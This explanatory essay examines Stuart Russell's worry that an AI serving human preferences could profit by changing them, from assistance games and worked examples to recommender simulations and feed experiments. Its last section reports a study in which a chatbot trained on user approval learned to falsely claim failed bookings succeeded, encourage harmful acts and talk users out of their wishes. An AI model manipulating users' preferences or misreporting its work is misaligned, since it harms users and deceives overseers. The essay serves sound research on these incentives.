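# Stuart Russell's worry that an AI serving human preferences might change them

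## Russell's argument: why a machine might change what people want

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author with Peter Norvig of a widely used textbook on artificial intelligence. He argues that AI researchers have long built their machines on a mistaken plan, and he proposes instead a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences and which starts out unsure what those preferences are. Russell himself raised a weakness in this proposal. People's preferences change with experience, and a machine shapes the experience of the people it serves. It could therefore succeed either by giving people what they want or by changing their preferences to ones it can easily satisfy. This argument is about the machine's incentive, meaning what would raise its score. Whether any machine has changed anyone's preferences, and whether this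 incentive was the cause, are separate questions that need their own evidence.

Russell uses "preference" to mean a person's ranking of whole possible future lives, so a single choice, such as clicking on a video, reveals very little about it. He supposes that a person with enough time and unlimited visual aids could look at two future lives laid out in full and say which she would rather have, or that she is indifferent. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes these more technically as preferences "among lotteries over complete futures", so the ranking covers gambles as well as certainties.

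### The standard model and Russell's alternative

Russell rejects what he calls the standard model, in which designers write down a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. A route-finding program gets a destination and a penalty for each stretch of road. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, gets a reward function and learns whatever behaviour collects the most reward over time. This works in chess, where the rules define winning, but much less well where designers can't list everything that matters. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*, Russell gave the example of a person who asks for coffee. She would rather have coffee than not, but she doesn't want the machine to empty her bank account or kill anyone to get it, and a standard-model machine is given only the goal of getting coffee.

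Russell describes the general pattern in "The Purpose Put into the Machine", his chapter in John Brockman's collection *Possible Minds* (2019). A system that optimises an objective may push anything the objective leaves out to an extreme value if doing so helps. A fixed objective normally leaves out people's preferences, so it gives a machine no reason to avoid changing them when that would raise its score.

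The alternative rests on three principles, which Russell set out in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and restated in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The first is that "the machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences". The second is that the machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are. The third is that its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, which Russell takes to include commands, requests and even inaction.

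The formal version is an assistance game, in which a person and a robot share the same payoff but only the person knows what it is. In Russell's example in *Possible Minds*, Harriet likes paper clips and staples, and Robby makes them for her. Her happiness with *p* paper clips and *s* staples is θ*p* + (1 − θ)*s*. θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples, but as far as Robby knows it could be anything between 0 and 1. Harriet first makes two items as a demonstration. Robby can then make ninety paper clips, ninety staples, or fifty of each. If she makes two staples, Robby concludes that she is keen on staples and makes ninety, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, he makes fifty of each, worth 50. Both therefore do best when Harriet uses the demonstration to teach Robby what she likes and he learns from it.

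The same uncertainty gives a robot reason to let people switch it off. A person switches the robot off when it is about to do something she doesn't want, so a robot that aims to satisfy her preferences does better if she can stop it.

### How the worry entered Russell's work

Robby can't change θ, the human's preference, in this game. It stays at 0.49 throughout, and Robby's only task is to learn that value. The rest of the *Possible Minds* chapter also treats preferences as hidden facts about a person, with human choices as the evidence. When Russell lists the difficulties of the approach, he names irrational and weak-willed behaviour, conflicts between people, and people who enjoy the suffering of others. He doesn't mention that preferences might change, or that a machine might change them.

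The closest he comes there to describing a machine that changes what people want is what AI researchers call the wireheading problem. Suppose a person periodically gives the machine a numerical reward for how well it has behaved, and the machine's task is to maximise the total. Its best solution is to take control of the person and force them to keep giving the maximum reward. This corrupts the person's reports, but it would work just as well if their preferences never changed.

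Russell had gone further two years earlier in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, where he considered a robot that modifies a person so that her reward function becomes easier to maximise. His answer was to require the robot to maximise her *original* reward function, so that it gains nothing by modifying her. By February 2019, the slides for one of his talks, hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), listed "plastic/adaptive preferences" among the ways real people depart from the simple model. By the time *Human Compatible* came out later that year, Russell no longer wanted machines tied to the preferences people started with. The book discusses the subject for several pages in its ninth chapter, under the heading "Time and change".

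### The argument in *Human Compatible*

Russell begins by observing that no sensible person today would want a machine to carry out the preferences of second-century Rome, with its gladiators and slaves, and that later generations may find present attitudes to animals just as repulsive. A machine that kept serving the preferences of its first users would hold later generations to standards they had abandoned. Russell therefore wants machines to learn the "current preferences of current humans" and to keep learning as those change. He does not call all such change progress, since it may only be drift.

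Biology supplies some of a person's preferences, such as the wish to avoid pain, hunger and thirst. Because human biology has stayed fairly constant, Russell attributes the rest to culture and family. He suspects that children do something like inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring what someone wants from their behavior. Children infer what their parents and peers want and adopt those preferences as their own. In his 2022 essay, Russell points out that newborns lack the rich, culturally informed preferences of adults. The plasticity of preferences is therefore hard to treat as a defect, since nobody would acquire those adult preferences without it. Media, governments, friends, employers and direct experience continue to shape people's preferences in adulthood. One of his examples is the Third Reich, many of whose supporters may not have started out wanting anything like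 genocide.

This is hard to reconcile with preference autonomy, a principle Russell takes from the economist John Harsanyi. As Russell describes it here, the principle seems to entitle people to whatever preferences they have and to forbid anyone else to change them. Russell replies that every experience changes a person's preferences. "Machines cannot help but modify human preferences, because machines modify human experiences," he writes. So the principle can't mean what it appears to mean, unless everyone violates it constantly.

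Russell treats some apparent modifications of preferences as harmless. A *preference update* happens when Harriet is unsure of her own preferences and learns more about them, as when she tastes an unfamiliar fruit and fills a gap in her ranking of lives in which she eats it. A *preference change* comes from something other than evidence about her existing preferences. Russell's extreme cases are drugs and brain surgery. He admits that the distinction can be difficult to draw in practice. Harriet behaves the same way after an update as after a change, since in both cases she now picks something different. A machine that learns about her only from her behaviour, as Russell's third principle has it, would need further evidence about what led her to switch.

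Preference change raises two problems. The first is which preferences should govern a decision, the ones Harriet has when she makes it or the ones she will have during and after its consequences. Doctors already face this problem, because people's wishes about treatment and end-of-life care often change dramatically once they become seriously ill. Even if illness hasn't impaired their judgment, someone has to decide whether the earlier or later wishes count. Russell later framed the question as a choice between serving the Harriet of 2022, the Harriet of 2035 or some average over time.

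The other problem is explaining why anyone would choose to change their preferences. Suppose Harriet prefers A to B, and could have an experience that she knows will make her prefer B to A. Afterwards she would choose B. That is a worse result by her current preferences, so Russell sees no obvious rational basis for her to choose the experience.

That argument seems right when A is available and the experience would make Harriet lose it, but it is weaker when she can't have A. Someone who longs for a career she will never have might gladly accept therapy that ended the longing. This fits Russell's definition of preferences as rankings of whole lives, since she prefers a contented life without the career to a miserable one without it. The exception matters for machines because persuading Harriet to stop wanting A can seem kind when A is hard to deliver, and may sometimes be kind.

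Russell illustrates the difficulty with the legend of Ulysses and the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors onto the rocks. Ulysses wanted to hear the song, so he told his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and ignore him if he later begged to be released. He foresaw that his preferences would change and said in advance which ones his crew should obey. A machine serving Harriet would often have to choose between her earlier and later preferences without such instructions, because most people don't see the change coming.

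The changes described so far are side effects, but Russell says an intelligent machine might also modify human preferences deliberately, "to make the preferences easier to satisfy". He gives social-media algorithms that maximise clicks as a current example. The machine he describes subtly influences a person's surroundings and gradually moulds her preferences, without anything as crude as surgery. He compares this with the way culture and propaganda fit people's wants to existing structures of power.

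Russell thinks it is impossible to forbid machines from ever changing people's preferences, because the mere presence of a useful robot is likely to affect what its owner wants. If it cooks dinner every night, she may stop caring about cooking or become fussy about food. A ban would rule out helpful robots as well as manipulative ones. Some influences therefore have to be acceptable, and Russell tentatively suggests that machines learn people's meta-preferences, their preferences about which processes should be allowed to change what they want.

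### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows where the incentive comes from. Suppose Harriet values A, such as a job in the field she trained for, at 10, and B, such as a job she could start tomorrow, at 2. The machine can deliver A with probability 0.3, or B for certain. If failure counts as zero, then by her present preferences trying for A has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 = 3, while B has a value of 2, so the machine should try for A.

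The machine could also steadily influence what Harriet sees and whom she talks to until she values B at 8, and then deliver B. This outcome scores 8 by her new preferences but still 2 by her old ones. The machine doesn't need to reverse her ranking, since she would still choose A over B if offered both. It only needs to raise her value for B above 3, so that she prefers a certain B to a 30 per cent chance of A.

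Which plan wins depends on when the preferences used to score it are held, and Russell's first principle doesn't specify a time. If the machine scores every plan by what Harriet wants at the moment of decision, changing her gains nothing, because the result is B and B is worth 2. This is close to the answer Russell gave in 2017. If the machine scores plans by how well the outcome satisfies her when it arrives, changing her wins by 8 to 3. The phrase "current preferences" can mean either. Scoring by her present preferences would also give the machine some reason to keep her away from people and books that might change her mind, because, as Russell notes, a preference change makes a person's future self less likely to do what her present self wants.

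Comparing 8 with 3 assumes that a point of value means the same thing before and after the change. Nothing in Harriet's choices guarantees this, because expected-utility theory leaves the zero and the unit of each person's scale open. Designers would have to pick a convention, and their choice would affect which manipulations raise the machine's score. With the current numbers, the machine gains nothing by talking Harriet out of wanting A, because it would then deliver B and score 2, which is less than 3. But if the designers rescaled her values so that her favourite outcome always counted as 10, the machine could score 10 by making her value A less than B and then delivering B.

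### The wrong objective and the right one

Two quite different machines could change Harriet. A recommender that maximises clicks has the wrong objective. If it changes its users, it does so to get more clicks, and its score doesn't depend on whether they are any better satisfied. A machine built on Russell's principles has the objective he recommends, and in the worked example it achieves that objective by changing her.

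Russell comes close to merging two problems in *Human Compatible*. He says a machine might deliberately change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, but his example is the click-maximising algorithm, which isn't built to satisfy anyone's preferences. He separates the problems better in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which lists click-through among the faults of the standard model, and ensuring that AI systems have no incentive to change preferences among the open problems of his own approach.

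The remedies differ too. If the problem is that a machine maximizes clicks, designers can give it a better objective, but a machine that aims to satisfy preferences already has one. Its uncertainty may not help much either. A machine that is unsure what Harriet wants can still expect some kinds of influence to make her easier to please, and it can probably predict her tastes more easily if it has shaped them itself. The off-switch is also a weaker safeguard here, because it relies on her objecting. Once she has come to value B at 8, she has little reason to stop a machine that is about to give her B, and her leaving the switch alone gives the machine no evidence about whether she would have agreed to the change beforehand.

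## The recommender example: how maximising clicks could change users

Russell's main example of a machine that changes people to raise its own score is the recommender system, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees. He makes the argument in chapter 1 of *Human Compatible*, as a small preview of the trouble that more capable machines could cause, and only refers back to it when he discusses preference change in chapter 9.

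Social-media algorithms typically maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown. Russell says the solution is to change users' preferences "so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people things they already like. The system can then feed them items they are likely to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. So the algorithm learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind, to increase its reward.

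Russell says the consequences include the resurgence of fascism, the dissolution of the social contract that supports democracies and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO, though he acknowledges that some people contributed. His later essay for the digital humanism movement, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, still states as fact that these algorithms learn to manipulate people, but says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism. Its source for the manipulation claim is a 2019 *Wired* article that Russell co-wrote.

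The step about predictability needs more support than Russell gives it. A user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but earns the platform nothing. The argument works only if there is some kind of item that extreme users click on more often than moderates click on anything. Russell hints at this when he says it is hard to imagine what a die-hard centrist would reliably click on. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) presents a mathematical model that fits his guess. The model's simulated recommender collected more clicks when users' opinions were more extreme, and under most settings it made opinions more extreme. But these results follow from the model's equations, and the paper does not test them against real readers.

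### Which algorithms would do this

Russell narrows the claim in an endnote. He writes that a simple supervised learning algorithm may not have this effect unless a company wraps it in A/B testing. Bandit and reinforcement learning algorithms will have it, he says, if they represent the user's state, either explicitly or implicitly through the history of interactions with her.

A supervised recommender learns from past records of who clicked on what. It predicts how likely a user is to click on each item and shows her the likeliest. Its predictions don't account for how seeing that item will affect her later clicks. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of its system to two groups of users and keeps the version that does better. If one version changes people so that they click more, and the test runs long enough for this to show, the company will keep that version even though no one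 planned the change.

A bandit algorithm learns as it operates by trying different items and increasingly showing the ones that earn clicks, while still experimenting occasionally. Reinforcement learning can also take later rewards into account. Its designers set a discount factor between 0 and 1 that determines how much a future click is worth now. At 0 the system is myopic, meaning that it counts only the next step. Near 1, a click many steps away counts almost as much as an immediate one.

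In an invented example with ten rounds, items that match a user's present tastes get 0.5 clicks a round on average, or 5 in total. Provocative items get only 0.3 clicks a round for the first three rounds, but by then they have changed her, and they get 0.8 in each of the next seven, for a total of 3 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.5. A myopic system, which maximises clicks in the current round, would therefore match her tastes, while a far-sighted system, which maximises the total, would show her provocative items.

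The two courses are tied after five rounds, at 2.5 clicks each. An A/B test that stopped after four rounds would favour the harmless version, by 2.0 clicks to 1.7, and a test that ran for all ten would favour the provocative one. The length of the test has much the same effect as the discount factor in reinforcement learning.

The example also suggests that Russell's note is too confident about bandits. An ordinary bandit counts only the current round, so its objective never favours 0.3 over 0.5, however much of the user's history it has. It could still change her preferences by accident. If its experiments happened to show her three provocative items in a row, it would then measure 0.8 for such items and keep showing them.

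### Looking ahead without being built to

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how a system not designed to look ahead can end up behaving as if it were. In the paper's terms, an incentive is *present* when some behaviour would raise the system's score, and *hidden* when the system learns as though the incentive weren't there. A myopic recommender may have a hidden incentive to change its users, since doing so would earn it later clicks that it doesn't count.

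In one test, Krueger and colleagues had a learner play a repeated game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and adds a full point in the next, so a myopic learner should never cooperate. Ordinary myopic learners almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. In large populations the learners often cooperated, though each still learned only from its immediate reward. This is close to Russell's point about A/B testing, because selection from outside favours long-term results that the learner's own training doesn't reward.

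Even without that outside selection, one myopic learner went wrong in three of five runs, where it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action. The learner seldom changed its move, so when it cooperated it had usually cooperated the round before, and its estimate for the present move included the reward from the earlier one. This supports Russell's remark about bandits slightly more than the ten-round example does.

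The same paper includes a toy news recommender, scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. When it puts an article at the top of the page, the reader's interest in that topic rises, and readers who dislike what they see visit less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. Below 60 per cent accuracy, it caused less change than ordinary training, so only the more accurate recommenders seem to have learned to raise their scores by changing users. The paper also tests moving each learner between separate groups of users, so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

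### Giving up clicks now to get more later

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested the far-sighted case. Their system shows a simulated user thirty political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. It trains on five users. The "strong left" one starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing post and 0.1 for the others. Whenever the system shows a partisan user a post from the other side, the user becomes more likely to click on posts from her own side, up to a ceiling of 0.75. The system isn't given this rule, only a record of the posts it has shown and which ones the user clicked on.

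Q-learning learned to use the rule. It spent roughly the first quarter of the thirty posts working out which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed her posts from the opposing side, which she rarely clicked on, and in the second half it showed her posts from her own. For the strong-left user, the first opposing post loses 0.3 of an expected click, and each later left-wing post can gain at most 0.35, so the plan increases total clicks only because enough rounds remain. The system did the reverse with right-wing users and followed the same pattern with users it hadn't trained on. The rule doesn't affect centrists, and the system showed them what they already liked.

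Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude policy that chose sources at random for ten posts and then stuck with whichever source was doing best. It got about as many clicks as the learning algorithm. They find this more worrying, because the algorithm kept settling on polarisation when something else would have done about as well. The result might equally mean that deliberate polarisation gained very few extra clicks. The comparison can't really settle this, because ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, so the crude policy also polarises people a bit.

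### Estimating and penalising the changes

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan et al., 2022), which Russell co-wrote, compares a recommender that maximises long-term engagement with one that maximises only immediate engagement. In the simulation, users' tastes and content are both directions on a circle, and the recommender gets more engagement the more closely they match. Users drift towards tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy. In two regions of the circle, users choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there. The researchers added these regions to create an incentive to make users predictable.

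Carroll and colleagues also wanted a way to catch such changes before a company releases a recommender. A company can't observe preferences, only what it showed people and what they chose. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of what users were shown and what they chose, so that it could infer a user's current tastes and predict her next choice. Designers could then test a new recommender on users simulated by the network before releasing it. The researchers give the network a formula for how tastes lead to choices, but it has to learn how tastes change from the histories.

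Deciding which changes to penalise is harder. The researchers name a few changes they are prepared to trust, called "safe shifts", and treat anything far from these as suspect, rather than defining bad changes. The area around the safe shifts is a *trust region*. Their two reference points are the tastes a user started with and the tastes she would have developed if the feed had shown her items at random. The penalised recommender has to choose content that scores well by both of these and by her tastes at the time, all weighted equally.

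The table gives average total engagement when the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

| Recommender | By tastes at the time | By starting tastes | By tastes after a random feed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the myopic one, but the things its users chose had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. We would expect this result from Russell's argument. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less far.

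The penalty worked, but it cut the recommender's engagement by about 30 per cent, to below the myopic system's. Carroll and colleagues describe engagement as only slightly lower, though a platform that depends on it would probably notice the drop. The method is also cautious by design, so it could penalise a feed for introducing someone to a composer she came to love. And a random feed is an odd stand-in for how people would develop if left alone, since they wouldn't choose their reading at random, though the researchers do present it as an approximation.

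When the recommenders trained on the imitation users instead, the network overestimated the unpenalised far-sighted recommender's combined score on the three measures, at 7.17 rather than the true 3.36. It still scored the penalised recommender much higher, which is what a designer would need to know to choose between the two.

### What a simulation can show when its authors wrote the rule

In all three studies, the researchers chose how users would change. Krueger and colleagues say that the change in their recommender happens "by construction". Kasirzadeh and Evans based their rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation, and they call their version greatly simplified. If they had assumed that opposing posts make people more moderate, showing such posts to partisans would not have served their algorithm's objective. The studies are therefore not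 evidence that real feeds make people more extreme, and the sizes of the effects depend on numbers the researchers chose.

They do show what a learning algorithm does when such a rule exists. Nobody programmed the Q-learning system to sacrifice clicks early on, or the population of myopic learners to cooperate. So Russell's claim that an algorithm will learn to change users when doing so increases clicks is plausible for some common training methods, at least in very small worlds where the algorithm gets plenty of practice. But Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the system would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will be like that.

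These studies also use "preference" much more narrowly than Russell does. They mean a probability of clicking, or a taste that drives the next choice, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of preference doesn't capture long-term preferences. Russell means how a person ranks whole future lives, and that ranking may stay the same even if she clicks on more angry posts than she did last year.

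More recent simulations vary the rule or try to avoid writing one. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations so that their preferences don't drift, a defence the earlier simulated users didn't have. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a study of feedback loops in recommendation, notes that modelling choices strongly affect the results of such simulations.

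Other researchers now simulate users with large language models. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each simulated user has a written psychological profile, a memory of past choices and a periodic step in which it reflects on its experience. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) found more polarisation under all four kinds of recommendation it tested than when the simulated users interacted only with their neighbours. Part of the increase came from faster exposure, since users with recommendations saw as much content in about 113 steps as the others saw in 200. Some difference remained when the researchers matched the amount of content.

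With language models, researchers don't have to write an equation for how opinions change, but the rule is then hidden inside the model, and someone has to check that it resembles how people change their minds. The polarisation result also compares having recommendations with having none, so it doesn't test whether a recommender that looks further ahead changes its users more, which is what Russell's argument is about.

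### Long-horizon learning in real products

Companies do use reinforcement learning on their users. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, describe Facebook's platform for it and report that models trained this way outperformed and replaced supervised systems at the company. Their main example is a system that decides whether to send or drop each push notification. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), the reward reflects people's interactions and activity on Facebook, as well as the volume of notifications sent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says Facebook made the switch because the supervised system couldn't capture value that arrives long after the decision to send. In an A/B test, the new system at first performed about as well as the old one, then outperformed it after retraining daily on data it had generated itself.

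Horizon includes a tool that bears directly on Russell's note. Before training begins, it checks whether the problem suits reinforcement learning by looking for something in the recorded situation that the system's actions affect and that also predicts reward. If it finds nothing, the system gains nothing by looking ahead, and Gauci and colleagues say the problem reduces to a bandit. If the problem passes, the system can get more reward later by changing something now. That could be something harmless, such as how many notifications a person has already had today, but the check doesn't distinguish this from a change in what she wants.

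YouTube has also worked on reinforcement learning for recommendation. Carroll and colleagues mention both YouTube and Meta, Facebook's parent company, and say that such work led to significant performance gains in real use.

Far-sighted recommenders were still not the norm in 2025. *RecoMind* (2025), which presents its own reinforcement learning method, describes traditional recommenders as typically "greedy one-step models" and reports growing interest in longer horizons. That longer horizon is often a single visit. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trains a recommender on stored records to maximise its total reward over a session. Such training doesn't reward giving up clicks today to make a user more predictable next month. But a company that ran A/B tests for several months might still end up selecting recommenders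 that make users more predictable.

An outsider applying Russell's argument to a particular feed would need to know how far ahead it counts reward, what it records about each user, how it weighs clicks against other goals and how long the company's A/B tests last. Companies publish some of this for some products, usually to show that a method improved their metrics. In Horizon, for instance, engineers calculate the reward by multiplying logged measures by weights they choose, and outsiders generally can't see the weights in use today. With better disclosure, outsiders could identify the feed's incentive to change users, but they still wouldn't know its actual effect on them. Three years after *Human Compatible* listed fascism among the consequences of maximising clicks, Russell and his co-authors wrote that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

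## What has been observed in real users of feeds and chatbots

A year earlier, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff had asked for such measurements in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021). He grants that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change what people want, but doubts that current ones do. Making people more predictable is hard, so he expects any gain from it to be lost in noise and to be much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already like. He adds that introducing someone to a new YouTube channel can make her later clicks easier to predict without changing her preferences, since she may only have learned that the channel exists. This is close to what Russell calls a preference update.

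Noise hinders a large company less than it hinders a researcher. One user's reaction to one video is mostly noise, but a company that tests two recommenders on a million users each can reliably detect a difference of about 0.004 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people vary). The point about existing tastes is stronger, because a system that learns from clicks will probably find the easier gains from catering to those tastes first.

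Russell's factual claim has three parts: recommendations change people, the change makes them more predictable or easier to satisfy, and the algorithm makes the change because doing so raises its reward. A study can support one part without providing evidence for the others. Researchers can record clicks or ask about beliefs and attitudes, but none of these is a preference in Russell's sense.

### What feeds change in people

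For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube's interface and controlled its recommendations. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in the United States, using real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, each person watched an opening video and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. Some people got balanced recommendations, with two videos on each side of the issue. Others got slanted ones, with three of the four on the same side as the video they had just watched.

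With slanted recommendations, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than they did with balanced ones, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. But people choosing at random would also have shifted by about 12 points, because the slanted set contained more videos of one kind. Since the observed shifts were no larger than that, they give no reason to think that anyone's tastes had changed.

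Liu and colleagues scored attitudes from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and found that the slanted recommendations had no detectable effect in most comparisons. The exceptions were small shifts in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who began with a conservative video moved 0.05. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, so they would probably have detected much larger ones.

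In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos. Sequences that grew more extreme changed attitudes no more than sequences that didn't. Almost 90 per cent of participants said they had learned something new, which fits Freitas-Groff's point about information, but whether the videos grew more extreme made no detectable difference to how much they learned.

People watched for an average of 23 minutes. That is long for a persuasion experiment, but a single session can't rule out the gradual process Russell describes. The recommendations also didn't adapt to each person's viewing history, as they would in a real feed.

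Longer experiments on real platforms also found little effect at first. Academics working with Meta during the 2020 US election gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one, and reported in 2023 that this had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suspected that switching an algorithm off might have little effect because it had already influenced whom people follow. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active US users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could also test the effect of switching the algorithm on.

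The table gives the effect of each switch in standard deviations, compared with people who stayed on the feed they already used.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
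| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Conservative share of accounts followed | +0.17 | +0.01 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except partisanship and hostility, while switching it off had no statistically significant effect on any outcome. The changes in attitude were small but not trivial. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2 per cent of those who moved to the algorithmic one called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed.

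The algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing even in a chronological feed. This seems to be part of why switching the algorithm off did so little. But people who had sought out the chronological feed may also react differently from other users, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

Of these outcomes, policy priorities come closest to preferences in Russell's sense, because people ranked issues such as inflation, immigration and crime against one another. But the experiment can't separate a change in preferences from a change in beliefs. Someone who sees more posts about crime may rank it higher because she now thinks it is more common, even though she cares about the same things as before.

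Hostility between parties changed when researchers targeted it directly. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,256 X users who installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model identified political posts that expressed attitudes such as hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, the extension moved such posts down some users' feeds for a week and added more of them to others'. *Science* published a later version of the paper in 2025.

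People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95 per cent intervals that only just exclude zero. During the week, anger and sadness also fell in the first group and rose in the second, by about four to five points out of 100, but there was no significant difference in emotions in the survey afterwards. Piccardi and colleagues last measured warmth the day after the experiment, so it is unclear how long that change lasted. A change in how people feel about a group also need not alter what kind of life they want.

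### Whether the change made users more predictable

None of these experiments tested whether people's clicks became easier to predict. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on increased engagement, but they measured it while people were still assigned to the algorithmic feed. Posts in that feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. People would probably use a feed of popular posts more even if their tastes hadn't changed. A better test would move both groups to the same feed afterwards, then compare how often they clicked and how accurately a model could predict their clicks.

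The change in whom people followed is at best a hint that their preferences changed. A user who followed an activist may well have become easier to predict, because the platform can use that follow to guess what she will click on next. But she may always have liked that sort of post and only now have found someone who writes it, as in Freitas-Groff's example of the new channel.

Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant changes in engagement. People who saw more hostile posts had a favourite rate of 5.46 per cent, compared with 4.48 per cent in their control group. People who saw fewer had a rate of 4.15 per cent, compared with 4.96 per cent in theirs. Both differences are in the direction that would support Russell's argument, and a company with millions of users could easily test whether they are real. However, the hostile posts got no more engagement than other political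 posts, so it isn't obvious that a platform would gain much by making people angrier.

### Whether the algorithm changed people to raise its reward

The YouTube experiments and the reranking experiment can't settle this question, because the researchers decided what people saw. But Gauthier and colleagues tested a ranking algorithm that a company had built for its own purposes. About 17 per cent of the posts in X's algorithmic feed were conservative, compared with about 15 per cent in the chronological one, and the algorithm also favoured political activists over news organisations. It might have favoured such posts because users' existing preferences led them to click on them, and the change in attitudes might have been a side effect. Gauthier and colleagues also say the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, though they cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm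 favouring right-wing posts well before Elon Musk bought the company.

The pattern of changes doesn't fit Russell's account especially well. If the algorithm were pushing people towards extremes because extreme users are more predictable, we would expect Democrats to move left as Republicans moved right. Democrats' views hardly changed, and Republicans and independents seem to account for the results, though the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. The account could still fit if the algorithm had learned that only some users were worth moving, but nothing in the experiment suggests that.

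Evidence from YouTube also counts against Russell's account. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) used automated accounts that first imitated real users' viewing histories. When an account with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant within about 30 videos, while the homepage recommendations took longer. The researchers conclude that people's viewing mostly reflects their own preferences and that the recommendations, if anything, make it more moderate. A system that profited from keeping people extreme would presumably continue recommending partisan videos for longer. But bots have no preferences to change, and the finding covers only the period since YouTube altered its algorithm in 2019, so it doesn't show whether Russell was right about the earlier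 version.

A platform could test this part of the claim directly by randomly giving some users a recommender optimized for only the next click and others one optimized for clicks over several months. If the long-term recommender changed people more, and in ways that later led to more clicks, that would be good evidence for Russell's explanation.

### Training chatbots on users' approval

With chatbots, researchers can also study the cause by training a language model to win approval and comparing it with the model they started from. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did this mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Within a few rounds of training, the model was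 encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and agreeing with extreme political opinions, because the simulated users rewarded it for doing so.

The result closest to Russell's worry comes from a setting in which a user asks the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool fails. Users tended to rate the model lower when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. The researchers then used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This stopped the lying, but the model learned instead to talk users out of wanting the trip it couldn't book, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

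In another setting, simulated users ask whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. They then had a good experience, which the researchers had written into the simulation, and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Here too the model raised its score by changing what the user did, but the researchers call this setup unrealistic.

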